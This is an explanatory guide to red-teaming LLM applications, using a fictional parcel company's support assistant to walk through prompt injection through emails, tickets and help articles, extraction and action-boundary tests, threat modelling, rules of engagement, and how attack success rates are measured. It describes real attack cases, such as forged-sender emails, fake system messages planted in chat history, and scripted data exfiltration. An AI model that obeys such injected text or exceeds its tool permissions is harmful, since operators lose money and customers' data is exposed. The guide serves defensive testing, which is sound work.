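# The LLM Red Teamer: Skills, Daily Duties and Methods of Testing

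## What a red teamer of language models tests

An LLM red teamer is a security tester who attacks software built on large language models (LLMs), with the owner's permission, so that the owner can fix faults before someone else exploits them. An LLM is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue any text it receives, one small piece at a time. Businesses connect LLMs to documents, mailboxes and payment systems. The red teamer tests the whole deployed system, which includes the model, its instructions, data sources, tools and permissions, and the surrounding software.

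*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the same colours for the United States and the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency applied the practice to computers in the 1980s, when its evaluators played the attacker against classified systems. Red teaming of language models is more recent. Less than a year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

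### One customer question, step by step

Fernway Parcels, a fictional company, runs a support assistant. The assistant searches a help library and past tickets (complaints and the staff's answers), reads customers' emails, sends replies, and can refund up to $50 without an employee's approval. Suppose a customer, Ana Reyes, writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for her $38 back.

Fernway's software begins the model's input with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to discuss only parcels, refund damaged goods up to the limit and keep each customer's details private. Reyes's email follows as the user message. The software then searches the help library and old tickets for passages that resemble her question and adds the best matches. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and they call the searched collection the corpus. Her question brings up an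 article on damage claims and a March ticket in which a different customer complained about a broken vase, so the model also reads that customer's words. The context is all the text the model reads when it produces an answer, whatever its source.

A model can only produce text, so to pay Reyes it writes a tool call, which is a line in a fixed format that names a function in Fernway's code. Here the line names the refund function and gives the parcel number and the amount. The software finds this line and runs the function, which returns a tool result, a short record with a payment reference. The software adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The model then writes a second tool call to email Reyes a reply with the reference. A model that chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps is an agent.

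A red teamer checks whether a rule, such as a $50 limit on refunds, is enforced by code in the refund function or only stated in the system prompt, where it depends entirely on the model's compliance. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* demonstrates the weaker design with an assistant deliberately built that way. The assistant had three tools, for checking the weather, fetching company documents and sending email, but an ordinary user was allowed to use only the weather tool. The software stated each user's permissions in a short text before the user's message, and no code checked them. In roughly 13% of the first round of test cases, the assistant did something the user had no right to ask for.

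*From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025), a talk by two members of NVIDIA's AI red team, describes the pattern that makes such systems attackable. Untrusted input reaches the model, which can be manipulated, and the model's output goes to a tool that acts on it. Reyes's email follows this path to a refund, and the ticket from March follows the same pattern. The talk also lists web pages, earlier conversation, memory kept between sessions and tool descriptions as possible inputs. A tester of any real assistant begins by finding out which inputs an outsider can write to.

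### Instructions and data in one stream

When the assistant answers Reyes, its context holds text from Fernway, Reyes, a stranger and the payment system. The model receives it all as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that LLMs process. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that developers try to keep the sources apart with role tags, which label each stretch of text as system prompt, user message, tool output and so on. The tags also set an order of authority. The system prompt outranks the user, and the model may use information in tool output but should never follow commands in it.

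The ranking holds only to the extent that the model has learned to follow it. Ye and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on models' internal activity to detect which role a model assigns to a piece of text. They wrapped identical passages in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. When text under a low-ranking tag imitated the style of a higher-ranking role, the classifiers detected the imitated role. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is fairly direct evidence that the tags do not work as their designers intended.

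Older software had a similar problem with SQL, the language of database commands. Some websites pasted whatever a visitor typed straight into a command, so a visitor could type a command of their own. Programmers learned to set the command's structure first and insert the visitor's words afterwards, so that the database treats them only as data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this solution does not carry over to language models because natural language, unlike SQL, has no grammar by which a parser can tell code from data.

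Security people call the resulting fault prompt injection. The model obeys an instruction in text from a party with no authority to give it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argued that the fault may never have a complete fix, because an LLM only predicts the next token and has no internal distinction between instructions and data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists candidate repairs, including separate typed regions within the context and an outside program that decides which text may authorise an action. It classes today's delimiters and role labels as useful practice that doesn't create a hard boundary.

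A tester can check Fernway's assistant for this harmlessly. The tester edits an old ticket to include a line asking any assistant that reads it to add the word HERON-41 to its reply. A unique, harmless marker like this is called a canary. If HERON-41 turns up in the email to Reyes, the tester has good reason to think that the assistant followed a stranger's text as an instruction. The tester can then investigate what else that stranger could have made the assistant do, which takes more work.

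### Answers that change from run to run

Reyes could send the same email twice and get two different replies. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Engineers can make the software always pick the most likely token by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but the output can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that an open model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

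The researchers traced the variation to how busy the server was. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes the model's choice between two tokens that are almost equally likely. When the researchers made the order independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. A red teamer testing someone else's assistant usually can't make this change because they don't control the server.

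An attack that works on one independent try in twenty will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, and a tester who stops after those ten tries will wrongly record that the defence held. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* points out that a single successful attack matters even if it isn't repeated, because it shows that the failure is possible.

LLM red teaming only partly resembles ordinary security testing. A conventional tester mostly looks for a malformed input that the code mishandles, and expects the same input to work again later. An LLM red teamer has no input grammar to break and can rephrase a request endlessly. An early NCSC post, *Exercise caution building off LLMs*, suggested that testers might need to borrow from social engineering, which involves talking people into breaking rules. Criminals have since done so. Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the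 Rules* reports that Meta admitted in June 2026 that attackers had talked its AI support assistant into giving them access to other people's Instagram accounts, without using malware.

### Red teaming and its neighbours

LLM red teaming is an authorised attack on a deployed system, imitating a realistic adversary, to find faults so that the owner can fix them. Published definitions vary in scope. The glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards institute, covers any structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often together with its developers, and does not mention an adversary. NVIDIA includes tests of models on their own and splits the field into security red teaming and content-based red teaming. Practitioners tend to define the term more narrowly. Stephens, in *AI Red Teaming Explained by AI Red Teamers*, confines it to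 attacks on real applications that contain AI. This definition is the closest to the work at Fernway, where the faults that cost money lie in the connections between the model and everything else.

Benchmarking is the related practice that people most often mistake for red teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a fixed scoring rule, which makes results comparable. A developer can train a model on the published inputs or patch against them, so, as NVIDIA notes, a bad score reveals weaknesses but a perfect one does not show that the model is secure. A red teamer, by contrast, changes the attack in response to what the system does. The distinction has become less clear, however. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teaming used to yield mostly qualitative findings and now often yields a percentage, the share of attacks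 that succeeded. Suppose Fernway's tester invents 200 attacks over two weeks and the company reruns them after every update. The tester was red teaming when inventing the attacks, but the reruns are a benchmark, which is useful but will become less informative as the developers fix the weaknesses it covers.

A penetration tester at Fernway would look for a way past the login page or into the payment server. In one of the several definitions NIST lists for *penetration testing*, assessors try to defeat a system's security features, usually under set constraints. Much of this work overlaps with the red teamer's, and Stephens says that most findings in AI applications are familiar security flaws that an attacker reaches by a new route. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) opens with a harder case, in which an assistant sorts security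 alerts for a company. Without stealing a password or entering a server, an attacker plants text where the assistant will later retrieve it, and the assistant downgrades a serious incident so that no analyst looks at it.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues count this as a penetration, provided the attacker has a feasible path, the AI's behaviour is observable, the attack harms a purpose the system exists to serve, and there is a stated threat model (who attacks, what they can see and change, and what they want). An ordinary wrong answer does not qualify. Their extension seems right, and it is less new than it looks, because NIST's definition of *red team exercise* already covers simulated attempts to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes, and paying refunds is a business process.

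Model evaluation measures what a model can do, or tends to do, whichever product it ends up in, while red teaming of a deployed system tests one product. NVISO's demonstration had elements of both. The testers attacked an application with users, permissions and tools, but the tools returned invented data and the only barrier was the model's judgement, so the failure rate measured how well one model followed a rule stated in text. The missing check in the code makes the exercise red teaming, because it is a fault in the application that a better model would not fix.

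Content-safety testing looks for offensive, dangerous or otherwise unwanted outputs. Its typical tool is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce content its safety rules forbid. Stephens excludes such testing of standalone models from red teaming. NVIDIA includes it, but notes that it requires ethicists or lawyers rather than the security specialists needed for security red teaming. A customer might talk Fernway's assistant into promising a $500 refund without any tool running or data leaking. NVIDIA lists promises made on the owner's behalf under content, but a red teamer should probably still report this one as a business fault if Fernway would feel bound to honour what its assistant puts in writing.

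Majumdar and colleagues argue that testing a finished product misses much of the point of red teaming, which began as a way to challenge plans. At Fernway, a red team following their approach would have asked, before anyone wrote code, whether a program that reads strangers' emails should be able to pay out money at all. Most paid engagements start too late for that, but the red teamer can still raise the question in the report.

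### Who does the work

Large developers keep their own teams. NVIDIA has one for language models and another for AI systems generally, and it postpones a release when a model falls short. Microsoft's team has written up its experience with 100 products. Companies like Fernway more often hire a consultancy. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test the leading developers' models. Developers also bring in contractors with knowledge their staff lack. Majumdar and colleagues cite research finding that most red teamers on staff have limited proficiency in linguistic, cultural, legal or ethical matters. There are also public exercises, though *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports few attempts to run them at scale.

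Bounty hunters work for themselves and collect a reward for each fault they report under a company's published rules. In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) describes Inti De Ceukelaire, who earned over $50,000 in a few weekends from customer-service chatbots without running an automated scanner. Some of the chatbots would email a transcript of the conversation on request. With a forged sender address and a plain instruction in the chat, De Ceukelaire got them to send someone else what amounted to a phishing email from the company's own trusted address. Fernway's assistant, which reads and sends email, would be an obvious target for the same attack.

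LLM red teamers, whoever employs them, spend much of their time on four kinds of test. In a prompt injection test, the tester puts instructions in a place that gives them no authority, such as an email or an old ticket, and checks whether the assistant follows them. Extraction tests try to get the system to reveal information it should withhold, such as its system prompt or a password carelessly left there. Action boundary tests try to get an agent to do something it isn't allowed to do for this user on this task, such as refund a parcel that belongs to another customer. Retrieval tests look for unauthorized retrieval, where the search returns a document the user has no right to read, and for corpus poisoning, where someone plants or alters a document to change the assistant's later answers or actions.

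## Scoping a test and the course of the work

Before running any of these tests, a red teamer needs written permission, a list of what the system can do and a clear idea of who might attack it. Definitions of red teaming vary, and Majumdar and colleagues report no agreement on how to structure the work or judge its results. A client and a tester who both say "red team the assistant" may have different jobs in mind, so they need to agree in writing on what the job is before the first attack.

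### Permission

Many of a red teamer's activities would normally break the client's own security policy, so testers work under a document called the rules of engagement. According to NIST's glossary entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, this document sets limits before the test starts and authorises the team to carry out the listed activities without asking again. A 2008 NIST guide to security testing gives more detail. It was written for ordinary computer networks but is easy to apply to an assistant like Fernway's. Its test plan covers what will be tested, who may carry out the test, the practical arrangements, how testers handle sensitive data, and what happens if something goes wrong.

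Fernway cannot give all the permission itself. Suppose it rents its model from an AI company and its servers from a cloud provider, and pays refunds through a payment company. According to the NIST guide, the owner of any outside network that hosts part of a system usually has to consent in writing too. These requests can go unanswered. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes asking several companies for permission to attack their closed models, which outsiders can use only through the company's own service. None replied, and the researchers did not test those models. A commercial tester should ask at the first meeting, because without consent, half the target may be off limits.

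### What the assistant can reach

The tester next lists every source of text the assistant reads and who can write to each one. The tester also lists every function the assistant can call and what the code checks before running it.

Fernway's product team would probably describe the assistant as a program that answers customers and pays small refunds, but the code may allow more. For example, the team meant the email function only for replies to the customer who wrote in, but if it accepts any address, an attacker could use it to write to strangers in Fernway's name. Such gaps between intended and actual abilities often turn up at this stage, according to ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026). The refund limit also needs checking, because if the code caps each refund at $50 but doesn't count them, a customer could collect $38 for the same lamp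 ten times.

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a community guide, has testers set objectives and scope before they study the system. In practice, testers probably have to alternate between the two. Nobody at Fernway would have thought to include "emails to strangers" in the scope before the tester read the email function's code.

### Working back from the harm

Microsoft's AI red team, which the company set up in 2018, describes its attacks in a common scheme. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, define its parts:

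- The system is the whole model or application under test.
- The actor is the person the testers imitate.
- Tactics, techniques and procedures are the actor's methods at three levels of detail. A tactic is a stage of the attack, such as reconnaissance. A technique is a way of completing that stage, and a procedure is the exact series of steps that someone would need to repeat it.
- The weakness is the fault that makes the attack possible.
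- The impact is the harm that follows.

One example is an assistant that summarises a user's emails. The actor is a scammer, who sends the user an email containing hidden instructions. The weakness is that the model is poor at telling instructions from data, so it puts a malicious link in its summary. The impact depends on what happens when the user clicks the link, and could range from stolen data to malware.

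The actor can also be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues imitate these users too, and they think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who wasn't trying to produce it. At Fernway, an employee who pastes last year's refund rules into the help library could cost the company money without meaning any harm.

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start with impact, the last element of the scheme, and work back through the paths that could lead to it. For example, Fernway might refund a customer for a parcel that arrived undamaged. For that to happen, the refund function has to run, which requires the model to write the tool call, and something in the context has to lead the model to write it. That could be the customer's message, an old ticket or a help article, and the tester's list already shows who can write to each. A tester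 who started with a catalogue of jailbreaks might spend the same two days trying to make the assistant swear and never test the refund function.

Testers who start from what the system can do and how it will be used can also skip tests that aren't worth running. Attackers sometimes hide instructions in base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that testing for this is probably a waste of time if the model can't decode base64. Use matters just as much, since a model that summarises patient records can do far more damage than the same model helping someone write fiction.

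This approach finds only the harms somebody thought of at the start. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that new abilities can bring harms that nobody has categorized yet. A sensible plan leaves some hours free to follow up whatever looks odd.

By October 2024 the Microsoft team had carried out over 80 operations covering more than 100 products. In one, testers chained three steps. They first used prompt injections in a language with little training text to identify the application's internal functions. They then planted instructions that led it to write a script calling those functions. Finally, they ran the script, which sent out private user data. They wrote all the injections by hand. A list of function names does little harm by itself, and a tester with no particular impact in mind might have recorded it as a minor leak. The pace of the work has since increased, from 67 operations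 in 2024, according to the technology site DIGIT, to more than 100 in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

### Fernway's threat model

Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) explain in *How Google Does It* that Google's AI red team begins an exercise by deciding who the attacker is, what that person can do and what they want, before working out how they would go about it. Fernway can combine this with Microsoft's method by listing both the harms and the people who might cause them. A threat model for the support assistant could have three attackers.

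| Attacker | Can write | Can see | May want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer with an account | Emails that reach the model as the user message; complaints that staff later file as tickets | The assistant's replies and their own parcel records | A refund for an undamaged parcel; another customer's address |
| Outsider with an email address | Emails to the support address, perhaps under a forged sender | Replies that reach an address the outsider controls | A refund on someone else's parcel; scam emails sent from Fernway's address |
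| Employee who edits the help library | Articles that the assistant reads whenever a question resembles them | The whole library, but not customers' conversations | Refunds for an accomplice; revenge on the company |

The outsider may not be the weakest of the three. If Fernway's software identifies customers only by the sender's address, an outsider who forges a customer's address gains that customer's powers, although the replies will go to the real customer. One of the red teamer's first jobs is therefore to check how the software identifies people.

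The customer has a slower second route, through complaints that staff file as tickets, but can't control whose question will retrieve a ticket and won't see whether the attack worked. The employee's route is more reliable, because an article about damage claims reaches the model nearly every time anyone reports damage. Fernway should test the employee's route even if it trusts its staff, because the same row of the table also covers a criminal who has stolen an editor's password.

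The threat model deliberately leaves out some attackers, such as a spy inside the company that supplies the AI model. Fernway can do little about a spy there, and the tester has no permission to imitate one.

### Rules, stop conditions and the log

Google gives its red team a wide choice of targets but strict rules of conduct. Fabian and Rosenblatt say that testers may attack only systems, services and devices that Alphabet, Google's parent company, fully owns and manages. They may not bribe, coerce or threaten anyone. They also may not touch real customer data, even when they find a flaw that would give them access to it, so they create synthetic accounts and attack those.

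The testers also keep a detailed log of everything they do. The log gives Google an audit trail, which protects the testers as well as live systems and data. During the exercise, it helps the defenders (the blue team) tell the testers' activity from a real attack. Afterwards, both teams compare the log with what the defenders noticed to see what went undetected.

The ownership rule suits a company that builds its own models and runs its own servers. Fernway owns much less of its assistant, so it needs the written consents. It can adopt the ban on real data more easily. If the assistant shows one invented customer another invented customer's address, Fernway has proved the leak without exposing anyone's private data. Invented data misses faults that depend on real content, such as a genuine password an employee once typed into a ticket, but Fernway's own staff can search the real tickets for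 such content.

Stop conditions define when the tester must stop testing. NIST advises the client and the testers to define in advance what counts as an incident and to decide what happens if the testers find a real intruder. Testing usually stops only on the affected systems and resumes when someone with the authority approves it. The plan should also cover how Fernway's security staff treat attacks they detect during an unannounced test, because they might otherwise report the tester to outside authorities.

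On one page, the agreement might look like this.

| Item | What Fernway and the tester agree |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find ways to make the assistant pay refunds Fernway doesn't owe, reveal customers' details or send emails Fernway didn't intend |
| Target | A private copy of the assistant with the same model, system prompt, search and functions as the live one |
| Attackers | Customer; outsider with an email address; employee who edits the help library |
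| Out of scope | The live assistant; payroll; the suppliers' own systems; attempts to deceive Fernway's staff |
| Accounts and data | Six invented customers and one editor account, with invented parcels and tickets; refunds go through the payment company's test mode, which moves no money |
| Permitted | Emails, attachments, and edits to the copied tickets and articles, with harmless canaries in place of damaging instructions |
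| Forbidden | Opening real customers' records; emailing anyone outside the test addresses; deleting logs |
| Stop and phone at once | A real customer's details appear; an email leaves the test addresses; real money moves; someone else seems to be attacking |
| Restart | Only the head of security can approve it, in writing |
| Log | Time, tester, account, exact input, everything the model read, tool calls, reply, and version of the model and system prompt, for failed attempts too |
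| Dates and contacts | Two weeks, office hours; the head of security and a named deputy |

The version numbers in the log matter because, as NIST warns, administrators sometimes tighten a system's settings before a test and restore the old ones afterwards, which makes the results look better than they should. This is even easier with a language model, since a developer can add a sentence to the system prompt in seconds.

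The wording of the scope can also change what testers find. Feffer and colleagues rewrote instructions from five real red-teaming exercises into 45 versions that named a harm in more or less detail. They gave every version to the same attacking model and collected 22,500 attacks on five open models. The kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, close to the 1.31 for the choice of target model. More detail didn't reliably raise the success rate. For physical harm, the share of successful attempts fell from 14.6% with the broadest wording to 12.5% with the narrowest, while for psychological harm it dipped and then rose to its highest level.

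The attackers in this experiment were language models, and people may well respond differently to a brief. Still, the lesson seems to apply to Fernway. If the scope is mostly about refunds, the tester will mostly find faults in refunds, and a report that doesn't mention the help library will be poor evidence that the library is safe.

### Simple attacks first

The first attack on Fernway's assistant is likely to be dull. The tester uses one invented account to send a polite email asking for a refund on a parcel that belongs to another invented account. If the assistant issues the refund, Fernway has a serious fault that took no special skill to find.

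Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend giving simple techniques priority over mathematically optimised ones. The optimised attacks they mean use gradients to calculate how small changes to the input would shift the model's output. The attacker makes the most promising change and repeats the process until the model produces the desired output. This takes a lot of computing and usually requires the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which are private in most commercial systems. It also targets only the model, while the application around it often has weaknesses that are easier to exploit.

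Real attackers seem to have reached the same conclusion. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research on 100 webpages that had apparently evaded an AI phishing detector. Their creators had used tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo. Handwritten jailbreaks also circulate far more widely on internet forums than optimised ones. In one of Microsoft's tests, a model that reads text and images usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the testers placed the instructions on a picture.

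In a more recent case, described in *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026), Google's security consultancy, Mandiant, tested a banking chatbot before its launch. The testers found an exposed connection to the server and used SQL injection to take control of the database machine. The application also accepted the chat history back from the user's side in an easily edited form, so the testers added fake system messages to it. The model treated these messages as genuine, which allowed the testers to make unauthorised changes to accounts. A team that tested only the model would have missed most of these weaknesses.

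The advice is weaker when its reasons don't apply. If Fernway ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, an attacker could calculate the gradients on their own copy. Even private weights are only a partial defence. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) cites research in which strings optimised on one model also worked on others. It also describes automated attacks that need no weights, in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt in response to the target's replies. These attacks are neither simple nor gradient-based, and an attacker can use them against almost any assistant that answers messages.

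Much of Microsoft's evidence is also getting old, since the operations it draws on ended in 2024. Feffer and colleagues found that their attack prompts failed as first written, and even after an automated method rewrote them, only about one attempt in six succeeded. They were asking bare models for harmful text, so the figure is weak evidence about refunds at Fernway. But a tester who had stopped after the first drafts would have reported that the models resisted the attacks.

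Bullwinkel and colleagues say attackers favored simple methods because most models at the time were cheap to jailbreak. If defenders raise that cost, attackers with enough to gain will pay it. Fernway's $50 limit offers less protection than it seems to, because an attack that costs $2,000 to develop pays for itself after forty refunds. Elaborate attacks are also becoming cheaper. Dheekonda and colleagues report that their AI agent reduces weeks of preparation to hours, though they work for Dreadnode, the company that makes it. Google's red team also prepares for new attacks that adversaries might attempt in future, which would be excluded if testers only imitated today's criminals.

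Testers should still try simple attacks first, mainly because they take little effort. Any that succeed reveal a fault, but if they all fail, the tester has learned little about what a patient attacker could do. The client should therefore decide in advance how much further testing to pay for.

### A working week

Public accounts of the job describe its duties better than its daily schedule. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners partly because most research concentrates on benchmarks and success rates and neglects how people do the work. *Organization Matters* (2025), which draws on interviews with 17 people in or close to red teaming in China, has one of the more useful descriptions of a day. One safety researcher starts by reading about new AI technology and possible threats, then plans tests with colleagues,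 sets up the test environment, runs simulated attacks, analyses the results and writes a report with suggested improvements. An engineer at another company describes a daily discussion in which the team decides who will attack what.

In job advertisements, Microsoft describes the work as "sprint based", meaning short periods of work towards a fixed goal. Its testers work alongside the safety, security and product teams before a product launches. OpenAI advertises for people who can build testing tools, automate experiments and follow a finding through to a decision, a fix or another test.

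The tasks in the following example week at Fernway come from these accounts and the NIST guide, but the timetable and events are fictional.

On Monday, two testers read up on recently published attacks and check that the private copy matches the live assistant. They send a harmless question about a late parcel to make sure the log records everything the model receives. In the afternoon, they try the simplest attacks by hand.

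The testers spend almost all of Tuesday writing code. One writes a script that sends the same message fifty times, saves every reply and tool call, and searches them for canaries. Dheekonda and colleagues say that testers spend more time building such tools than attacking. The complaint is believable, although they have a product to sell. In *Organization Matters*, 11 of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the existing ones, which some called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

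On Wednesday the testers divide the attacker roles between them. One plays the customer and the outsider, and the other edits help articles. By mid-afternoon, an outsider's email has made the assistant send a canary to a second test address. NIST advises testers to report serious faults as soon as they find them, so the two phone the head of security and spend the rest of the day working out which part of the system let it happen.

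On Thursday morning, a developer offers to fix the fault immediately. The testers ask for the change to go through Fernway's normal procedure, as NIST recommends, because changing the system prompt midday would make the morning's results hard to compare with the afternoon's. They then rerun Wednesday's attack with different wording and from different accounts.

On Friday, red teamers show the developers what they have found, tidy their notes and attend a status meeting. For a month-long penetration test, NIST suggests weekly meetings, with daily reports during the attacks. The meetings cover the work completed, the success rate, any problems and the most urgent findings.

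These meetings can be awkward. Eleven of the people in *Organization Matters* said that red teaming came in only after developers had built the software, when a serious finding means expensive rework. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that they should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Fernway's one-page agreement would help a tester in that position somewhat, because it lists the reasons for stopping the test, and an embarrassing result isn't one of them.

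## What counts as a successful attack and how success is measured

Fernway's testers could use the success rate they present on Friday to show either whether an outsider can make the assistant email a stranger at all or how often attacks of that kind work. The evidence for both looks much the same, a list of attempts with some marked as successes, but the two questions need different test designs.

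A single successful attack shows that a failure can happen. On Wednesday the canary reached the second test address, so Fernway knows the fault exists and can start fixing it. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an existence proof, and most of their criticism of success rates doesn't apply to it.

A tester who reports how often attacks work has to specify which attacks. If a tester writes 100 emails about refunds and 20 of them work, the 20% success rate applies to future attacks only if those emails are a fair sample of what future attackers will send. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want a threat model to define what counts as success, which goals attackers have and in what proportions, and what resources and information they start with. Fernway can probably define everything except the proportions, because nobody knows what next year's fraudsters will try. At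 the least, the attacks should suit the product. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the example of a banking chatbot, for which a score based on questions unrelated to banking could be misleading.

The definition of success needs the same care. Suppose an email gets the model to call the refund function for an undamaged parcel, but the function checks the parcel record and rejects the call. If the agreed harm is Fernway paying money it doesn't owe, the attack failed. The tester should still record the tool call separately, because a developer could later remove that check.

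### One log, four success rates

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that a judge marks as successful. A goal is something the attacker wants, such as another customer's address, and a tester may make many attempts to reach it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version that counts goals rather than attacks, despite the name. In this version, a goal counts as a success if any attempt at it works.

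Suppose Fernway's tester picks ten goals and tries each one 20 times. One goal succeeds on 14 tries, including the first. Two others fail on the first try but succeed later, one three times and the other once. The remaining seven never succeed.

| What the tester counts | Successes | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 18 of 200 | 9% |
| Goals reached on the first try | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Goals reached at least once in 20 tries | 3 of 10 | 30% |
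| Goals reached on all 20 tries | 0 of 10 | 0% |

All four figures are correct. The strictest measures how consistently an attack works, and *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the same measure. For Fernway, the 30% figure is probably the most useful, because a customer whose first email fails can send another.

A published success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for two models from the AI company Anthropic. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. For the older Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. Comparing the new model's 15-attempt rate with the old model's one-attempt rate would make the new model look four times easier to attack.

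### What repeated tries do to the rate

Let p be the chance that one try succeeds, so that the chance of failure is 1 − p. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next, the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. In every other case at least one try succeeds, so:

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

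With p at 1%, the formula gives about a 60% chance of at least one success in 90 tries and 98% in 392, even though the attack is the same in both cases.

Real results usually depart from this curve, mainly because some goals are much harder than others. At Fernway the average attempt succeeded 9% of the time. The formula predicts an 85% chance of success within 20 tries at that rate, but the tester reached only 30% of the goals. Most of the successes came from one easy goal, and extra tries didn't help with goals where every attempt failed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a similar pattern in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the tries had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and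 99% within 100.

Estimating p for each goal separately, applying the formula to each and averaging the results can underestimate the success rate over many tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested this method by making 100 tries at each of 159 harmful requests and predicting the success rate after 1,000. The predictions were too low by 12 percentage points on average. A goal with a true chance of 0.5% per try will fail 100 times in a row about 60% of the time. The tester then estimates its chance as zero, although 1,000 tries would almost certainly produce a success. Feng and colleagues cut the average error to 1.7 points by fitting a curve to the way chances varied across all the goals, which allows for small chances that 100 tries can't detect.

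Which attack works better can depend on how many tries the attacker gets. In tests against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters and capitals did worse than a trained attack model on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. To judge which attack is more dangerous, a tester therefore has to decide how many tries to assume the attacker will make.

Repeated tries also have to differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an experiment in which one group of 100 tries used the same prompt against a model at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. The answers differed only because of the way the server batched its requests. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of tries. A result near 1 means the tries varied, and a result near zero means the tester mostly recorded the same attempt repeatedly.

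People's behavior also breaks the independence assumption. An attacker who reads each refusal and adapts the next email may improve. A company that blocks an account after five suspicious messages ends the attempts early. For a real attacker, the formula is a rough guide to how quickly small risks add up, and Fernway shouldn't treat it as a forecast.

### When two rates can be compared

Red teamers often want to say that one system is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for such comparisons. Conceptual coherence means that the two quantities being compared are worth comparing. Measurement validity means that the scores actually measure those quantities. As a medical example of incoherence, they describe comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

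They found much the same mistake in a 2023 study of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. The study reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own attack and 0.31 for a well-known gradient-based attack. The new attack drew eight responses at each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words, for a total of 392 responses per request. A scoring program then picked the most promising one. The gradient-based attack got one final response per request. As the formula shows, a request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the extra tries alone could explain the gap. The new attack may still be better, but this comparison can't show that.

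Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 responses at every setting. On the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the success rate for a single response stayed at about 0.2 at nearly all settings, but the rate for at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

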